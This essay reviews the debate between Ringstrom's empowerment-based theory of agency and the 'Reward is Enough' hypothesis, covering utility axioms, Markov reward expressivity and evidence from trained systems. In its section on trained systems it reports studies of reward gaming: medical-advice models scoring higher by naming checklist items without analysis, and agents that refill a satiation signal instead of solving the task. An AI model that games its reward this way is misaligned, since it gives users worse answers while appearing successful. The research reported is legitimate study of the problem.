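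Another question is why an agent should want control. Salge and colleagues answer that preparedness is a rough guide to survival and reproduction, so evolution may have produced organisms that act as if they maximized empowerment when they have no specific goal. That's sensible, but a defender of reward can similarly say that evolution made satiation rewarding because animals that sought it left more offspring. Both explanations end with natural selection. Ringstrom's agent can give a reason for wanting the water, but it has no further reason for wanting empowerment, which is an aim its designer gave it.

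*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) shows that an agent's empowerment gives a lower bound on its average reward across many possible goals, under certain assumptions, including that the agent is more likely to choose actions with higher expected reward. An agent that doesn't know what it will want next year therefore has good reason to seek empowerment now, which suits Ringstrom's interest in lifelong learners. But this also suggests that empowerment is valuable because of the goals it may later serve, and those goals would then have to come from something else.

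### Rest, care and the limits of control

Fritz Sommer, another participant in the debate series, objected in the closing session that empowerment is sometimes useful but "too compulsive" as a general principle. He gave the example of a person balancing a pole. Someone who does this well keeps the pole still, so the mutual information between their actions and sensations is low, and they aren't maximizing empowerment.

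The example is weaker than it looks, because empowerment measures what an agent could do from a state, whether or not it does it. A light touch can tip an upright pole either way, so the person balancing it has a lot of potential control even when they don't use it. In Jung and colleagues' pole-balancing tests, the agent swung the pole up and balanced it from a wide range of starting positions only by seeking states of high empowerment. Sommer's description fits a different quantity, the information that actually flows while the pole is still.

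Ringstrom replied to Sommer that empowerment is necessary as well as useful. He knows of no other information-theoretic measure that explains how things become valuable in context, and he called this a "hard constraint on theories of intelligence". Sommer accepted that empowerment can matter in some contexts but denied that it is a universal principle. Ringstrom's reply gives a reason to take empowerment seriously, but the lack of a known alternative doesn't show that none is possible.

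The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik worries about the opposite, that an agent which maximizes empowerment will settle down too soon. Hadi Vafaii, in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, reports that she suggests children seek gains in empowerment and not just a high level of it, since they tire of a toy as soon as they have mastered it. Ringstrom's formula also uses gains, but this doesn't change which plan the agent chooses. All the plans start from the same level, so the plan with the largest gain also has the highest final level. An agent already at the highest level it can foresee has no reason to leave, unless it learns of something new to control.

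*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as how much an agent's observations influence its later actions, and empowerment as the reverse, how much its actions influence its later observations. Abel illustrated the pair with a violinist improvising with other musicians. Her empowerment is how much her notes change what they play, and her plasticity is how much she responds to them. The paper proves that over any period, an agent's plasticity and empowerment can't add up to more than a limit set by the length of the period and the range of possible actions and observations. Singh and Precup, who co-wrote "Reward is Enough", also co-wrote this paper.

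An agent that reached this limit of control would have to stop responding to what it observed, which would be a serious defect in a lifelong learner. But an agent well below the limit can increase both its control and its responsiveness. Abel also works mainly with the influence a particular agent actually exerts, while Ringstrom uses the most it could exert. The theorem is therefore a reason for caution about Ringstrom's proposal, but it doesn't refute it.

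Rest is easy to explain if the world-model includes fatigue. A tired animal can do less, so sleep increases its later options much as a drink does. Reward-based theories can explain rest too. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes an agent that tries to keep its internal state close to ideal levels and can choose to sleep when fatigue builds up. Ringstrom and Schrater object that the computation in this family of models grows too fast as internal states are added.

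Reproduction is harder to explain, since offspring take a great deal of an animal's time, food and freedom. Even *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, a post that argues that empowerment explains most human values, concedes that it can't be the only explanation, because organisms would then never mate.

To explain care for others, the theory must include the empowerment of someone other than the agent. Gopnik proposes that a caregiver tries to increase another person's empowerment over many years, which seems a better description of raising a child than keeping the child fed and safe. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (2017) similarly uses empowerment to describe how a robot could protect a human partner as well as itself. This might also explain the badger's errand, if honey and flowers let its friend do more.

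Ringstrom's formula for valence includes only the agent's own empowerment. If a parent dies to save a child, the parent's empowerment falls to 0 bits, so the plan can't look good unless the child's empowerment counts too. Counting both requires a way to decide how many bits of the child's empowerment are worth one bit of the parent's, which the formula doesn't provide. The weighting problem that Ringstrom raised against reward therefore applies to his own agent if it cares about anyone else.

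## What defenders of reward have answered

Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton don't appear to have answered Ringstrom in print. Searches of the web and preprint servers found no reply, but they didn't include a citation index and covered only some of the four researchers' recent talks. The searches found one outside paper, *Agent-centric learning* (2025), that cites Ringstrom's 2022 paper. Authors leave most criticism of a famous paper unanswered, so their silence is weak evidence of anything. But other researchers have defended reward in Ringstrom's presence, and a group that included Singh and Precup has proved theorems that bear on his argument.

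### The debates at Berkeley

Ringstrom came closest to a direct exchange in the RL Debate Series, which Hadi Vafaii organized at UC Berkeley's Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience from October 2025 to January 2026. Adam Lowet, who studies how the brain represents value, was the main advocate of reinforcement learning there. According to Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 4*, Lowet presented causal evidence in his session that the brain computes a full probability distribution of value instead of a single number.

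Lowet's finding suggests a partial answer to Ringstrom's complaint that a value function is a "scorecard". The thirsty animal's long path and its risky shortcut both had a value of about 0.478. A distribution of returns distinguishes them, because the long path always returns 0.478, while the shortcut returns 0.9 about half the time and otherwise nothing. But a return of 0.9 could be a full drink on the second step or a slightly smaller one on the first, and once several rewards are added together, the animal can't work out from the total which events produced it. The distribution shows the risk, but not the times and places that Ringstrom's option kernels record.

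In the closing session, Vafaii asked the six speakers how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains, and how far it can take engineers who want to build agents. Sensorimotor AI reports these estimates:

| Speaker | Biological behaviour | Building agents |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Lowet | 10–20% | from 50% to 90% where rewards are verifiable |
| Tom Ringstrom | 20–30% | about 80% for robotics, nearer 10% for general intelligence |
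| Eli Sennesh | 10% | 80% |
| Fritz Sommer | 10% | "higher than 10%" |
| Anne Collins | 10–20% | about 30% |
| Niels Leadholm | 20% | no figure |

These are informal guesses by a handful of people who disagreed about what counts as reinforcement learning. Sennesh reached 80% only after Vafaii pressed him to include a common way of fine-tuning language models. Surprisingly, Ringstrom gave reinforcement learning more credit in biology than Lowet, who was defending it. Lowet reasoned that the basal ganglia, the brain structure most associated with reinforcement learning, take up only 1.5% of the brain's volume, and that reward maximization doesn't capture much of what people do, such as walking or reading. Volume is a poor guide to influence, since a small structure could control the rest of the brain. But Lowet wasn't defending the view that all of intelligence serves reward. Ringstrom gave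 reinforcement learning a 0% chance of explaining his example of the move to a new city.

Lowet made his best argument in reply to Sennesh, who wanted to abolish the value function. Sennesh called the reward function an existence proof, because utility theory guarantees that some function fits the choices of any coherent agent but doesn't explain how to find it or how a brain might use it. Lowet answered that engineers already construct value functions with great success, and that these functions explain how animals learn as well as what they choose. This is a good reason to keep value functions, but it doesn't address Ringstrom's claim that a planner needs something else for long sequences of goals, or explain where the reward comes from.

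After Sommer left, the other five speakers designed an imaginary Mars rover, each adding one component. Leadholm chose Ringstrom's empowerment, and Ringstrom chose the ability to reason about time, so that the rover could work out whether its battery would last until it reached the base. Sensorimotor AI concluded that the rover would survive but wouldn't yet know what to do. If that's right, it is awkward for Ringstrom, whose agent is supposed to get its goals from empowerment. But an informal thought experiment can't settle the matter.

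### What rewards can and cannot express

In the same year as "Reward is Enough", Singh and Precup co-wrote a paper on expressing goals through reward, *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a learner, Bob, to do a task and can influence him only through reward. She must use a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state, the action and the next state. They prove that no such reward exists for some tasks, such as "always move the same direction" on a grid. If the state records only Bob's position, the reward can't depend on which way he moved last.

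A guard who patrols twice a day makes the difficulty easier to see. Each patrol goes left (L) or right (R), and the guard must not take the same path twice in one day. Let LR stand for the total reward for going left and then right, and so on. Whatever rewards Alice chooses,

LL + RR = LR + RL

because both sides add up the same four rewards. If LR and RL both earn the maximum, M, then LL and RR add up to 2M. Neither can exceed M, so both forbidden patrols earn M as well.

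Abel and colleagues found that such tasks are common. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions, and in nearly all settings some of the sets had no matching reward. They also proved that Alice can sometimes express a task in each of two environments, but not with a single reward that works in both. This lends some support to Ringstrom's complaint that rewards are hard to reuse. But they also gave efficient algorithms that either construct a suitable reward or report that none exists. The McGill lecture slides on *Reward is Enough* cite this work as evidence that finding the right reward is sometimes "surprisingly easy", and call maximizing it efficiently "our challenge as RL researchers".

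The theorem helps Ringstrom less than it might seem to. Alice can solve the guard's problem by adding the morning's path to the state, much as Ringstrom's planner records which items the badger has collected. Without that record, his goal function would fail too, because it also depends only on the current state and action.

Bowling and colleagues went on to identify exactly which goals a Markov reward can express. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions, and over gambles between histories. The preferences must satisfy five axioms:

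1. Completeness: given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent. It never finds them impossible to compare.
2. Transitivity: an agent that likes an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, likes the apple at least as much as the chocolate.
3. Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin flip between apple and chocolate to the same flip between banana and chocolate.
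4. Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some weighted coin flip between apple and chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor, γ, that depends only on that step.

The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five if and only if there is a utility function u with

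u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

where t · h is the step t followed by the history h, r(t) is the reward for that step, and the discount γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. The guard violates the fifth axiom, since a shared first step may weaken a preference but can't reverse it, and the guard wants to go right after going left and left after going right. If rewards could depend on the entire past, the first four axioms would be enough, because the designer could pay the agent the change in utility at every step. Such an agent might need a perfect memory.

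The fourth axiom, continuity, offers Ringstrom a better argument against the reward hypothesis than his example of *The Legend of Zelda* does. His planner ranks plans by their probability of success and uses speed only to break ties. If a fast route and a slow route are both certain to work, it prefers the fast one, and it prefers either to failure. Continuity requires some gamble between the fast route and failure to be exactly as good as the slow route. No such gamble exists, because the planner ranks any gamble with a risk of failure below the slow route, and a gamble with no risk is the same as the fast route. No single reward function can express this ranking over all possible gambles, so strictly speaking this goal falls outside the hypothesis. In practice this matters little, because a discount factor close enough to 1 leads to the same choices in any one finite world.

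A constraint on an average can also make preferences violate independence. Suppose a courier prefers the fast road but must stay within budget on average. The fast road puts the courier one coin over budget, and the slow road leaves one coin to spare. Choosing between them at random with equal odds keeps to the budget, but always taking the fast road doesn't, so the courier prefers the random choice. Now suppose a closure forces the courier onto the slow road half the time under either plan. Planning to take the fast road now keeps to the budget and uses that road twice as often as choosing at random, so the preference reverses, which violates independence. Ringstrom's constraints don't cause this conflict, because a violation makes the run where it happens a failure, regardless of how other runs turn out.

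*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* treats the axioms as a reason to use reward functions carefully. It points out that writing down a reward function rules out incomparable values, and that happiness and justice may be incomparable. It asks researchers to be open to other ways of expressing goals. Ringstrom's proposal could be one of them, but it wouldn't help with incomparable values because it also puts everything on a single scale.

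In March 2026, Ringstrom suggested to David Abel, the paper's lead author, that there has to be a reason for preferences and that empowerment provides it, according to Hadi Vafaii's *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)* (2026). Abel found the discussion fascinating. When later asked how the reward hypothesis relates to the origin of rewards, he said that the two questions are related but researchers can address them separately. His formal version of the hypothesis takes preferences as given and concerns only whether reward can express them. Abel thus granted that the theorem doesn't explain where preferences come from, but he didn't accept that empowerment does.

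Michael DeWeese defended reward more warmly in the same discussion. He argued that brains have a common currency, roughly dopamine, which lets people compare a walk on the beach with an apple. He also argued that apparent violations of the axioms may come from shortcuts in a brain with limited resources. This is a fair answer to the worry about incomparable values, but Ringstrom could still ask why a walk on the beach triggers any dopamine.

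According to Vafaii, Abel pointed out two weeks later that every agent's behaviour is consistent with many reward functions, including the trivial one that rewards it for doing exactly what it did. This supports Ringstrom, because it means that saying an animal maximizes reward explains very little by itself. But Abel also cited a 2017 result by Amin, Jiang and Singh that enough interventions can narrow the candidates to a single reward function, apart from its scale and zero point. A claim about what an animal finds rewarding can then be wrong, so it is more informative than Ringstrom's criticism suggests.

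### Where Sutton and Silver look for goals and rewards

Sutton has proposed a way for an agent to invent its own goals. In a lecture at MIT on 13 May 2026, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he played a video of a baby moving from toy to toy and trying to make a sound happen again. "We have to create our own sub-problems," he said. His proposed architecture, OaK ("options and knowledge"), would create these in five steps, according to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*. The agent constructs a feature of its experience, sets itself the subtask of attaining that feature, learns an option that does so, learns a model of what the option leads to, and plans with the model.

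This is surprisingly close to Ringstrom's agent, which also finds its own candidate goals and plans with models of options. The main difference is that here the goals serve reward. In *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2023) have the agent pursue its original reward plus a bonus for attaining a chosen feature, so each subtask still takes the main reward into account. On this view, moving to a new city could be a subproblem that a person invents in pursuit of more basic rewards, and Ringstrom's 0% looks overconfident. But OaK is still mostly a plan. Sutton told the MIT audience that he couldn't show large-scale examples because the field doesn't yet have reliable continual learning, the ability to keep learning without losing old knowledge.

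Sutton also shares some of Ringstrom's dissatisfaction with planning research. On a 2026 podcast, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that the field has no instances of an agent that learns a model and then plans with it. Javed, who founded the company Oak Lab with him, narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the agent discovers for itself. They would be unlikely to adopt Ringstrom's remedy, though. Sutton famously argued that methods that scale with computing power eventually beat methods that rely on built-in human knowledge, and Ringstrom's badger starts with a complete model that people have divided into position, hydration and items. Sutton would want the badger to discover that division itself, but nobody has yet shown an agent doing this at the scale he or Ringstrom has in mind.

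Silver and Sutton argued in a 2025 preprint that agents should learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human data. According to *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, which quotes the preprint, they expect an agent with rich connections to the world to find "no shortage of grounded signals" on which to base its reward. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* presents Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, as an attempt to build a "superlearner" of this kind. Grounded signals address the practical worry that people can't judge everything an agent does, but they don't resolve Ringstrom's, because somebody still has to decide which signals count and how much, and having more signals makes that choice harder.

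Sutton has a better reply to the objection that an agent merely receives its reward. Taha reports that Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas observed in a 2023 discussion that motivation is involuntary. For example, a person who enjoys pizza can't just decide to dislike it. If people don't choose their basic likes and still count as agents, then receiving a reward can't disqualify a machine from being an agent. Ringstrom could answer that people can at least work out what the pizza does for them, but a reward maximizer with a good world-model can do that too.

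### Evidence from trained systems

Lowet's estimate of 50% to 90% rests on the record of language models. Developers first pretrain such a model to predict text that people wrote, then reward it for correct answers in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check them. This has worked very well. Silver and Sutton point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad through "continual interaction with a formal proving system", as quoted in TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*

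That success is good evidence that reward can greatly strengthen an ability. It is weaker evidence that reward can produce one from little, because, as Lowet notes, the pretrained model must already solve the task at least occasionally. A model that succeeds on average once in a hundred tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and so of getting a reward to learn from. If it succeeds on average once in a million tries, the chance is about 0.01%. The McGill slides credit the major recent advances in language to predicting the next word, though they suggest that maximizing reward may lead to a richer command of language. None of this refutes "Reward is Enough", which never required a blank slate, but the evidence doesn't test the claim that an agent would pick up grammar while pursuing something else.

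Mathematics also suits planning. Sutton noted on the podcast that in Go and in formal proof the rules are known, so the agent doesn't have to learn a model of its world. Sommer had made the related point at Berkeley that reinforcement learning looks strong in engineering partly because engineers choose narrow tasks with clean rewards.

When correct answers are harder to check, designers run into the weighting problem Ringstrom describes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) examines rewards for medical advice that add up points from a checklist. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add as many points as a reminder to drink water. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the model may not have, while pretraining has already taught it nearly everything it needs to give the reminder, so maximizing reward does not push the model to improve at the decision. When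 the researchers altered an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, they found that naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score considerably. Better checklists may help, but people still have to write them.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tests a setup closer to the squirrel example in "Reward is Enough", where the reward is satiation. Its agents learned with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and received a satiation signal with a provable cap on its total. In both tasks, they ended their episodes with their needs relieved and the task unsolved, although solving it would have earned more reward. An agent that could refill the signal for itself did worse than one with no signal, and a modest penalty for refilling restored performance on the task. The reward function was correct in the sense that the best policy solved the task, but the learner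 failed to find that policy. The result therefore counts against the conjecture that reward-driven learners will become generally intelligent in practice, but not against the claim that intelligence serves reward. The experiments covered only two tasks and one algorithm.

A cleaner test would be to put a learner with no human data in a rich world, give it one simple reward, and see which abilities it develops. To test Ringstrom's claims about planning, researchers would also need to look inside the trained network for something like his factorized kernels, since good performance alone wouldn't show how it plans.

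### Whether Ringstrom's agent refutes expected utility

The Alignment Forum post that recommended Ringstrom's 2022 paper drew a much larger conclusion from it. The post took Ringstrom's self-preserving agent to disprove a common assumption in AI safety, that expected utility maximization describes agents better as they become more capable and consistent. To disprove this, the agent would have to make choices that break the axioms of utility theory without becoming worse at what it is trying to do.

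The agent's choice of goals is consistent with von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. When it drank first for a certain 3 bits of empowerment instead of gambling on a distant key for an expected 2.8, it was maximizing expected utility, with empowerment as the utility. Their theorem applies to any agent whose preferences satisfy these axioms, even if the agent receives no reward signal and doesn't represent a utility function.

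The post quotes Ringstrom's example of a wallet that holds at most 999 coins, which he uses to argue that some processes don't work like accumulating reward. His argument is about adding up rewards over time, which utility theory doesn't involve. A utility function can score whole outcomes, so it doesn't have to give credit for coins that don't fit.

The later planner, which puts certainty before speed, would have been a better example because it does violate continuity. Even that is a small departure from utility theory. Melvin Hausner showed in 1953 that the theory still works without continuity if it uses several numbers instead of one, and this planner could compare probability of success first and time second. It is also not obvious that a more capable agent would care so little about delay.
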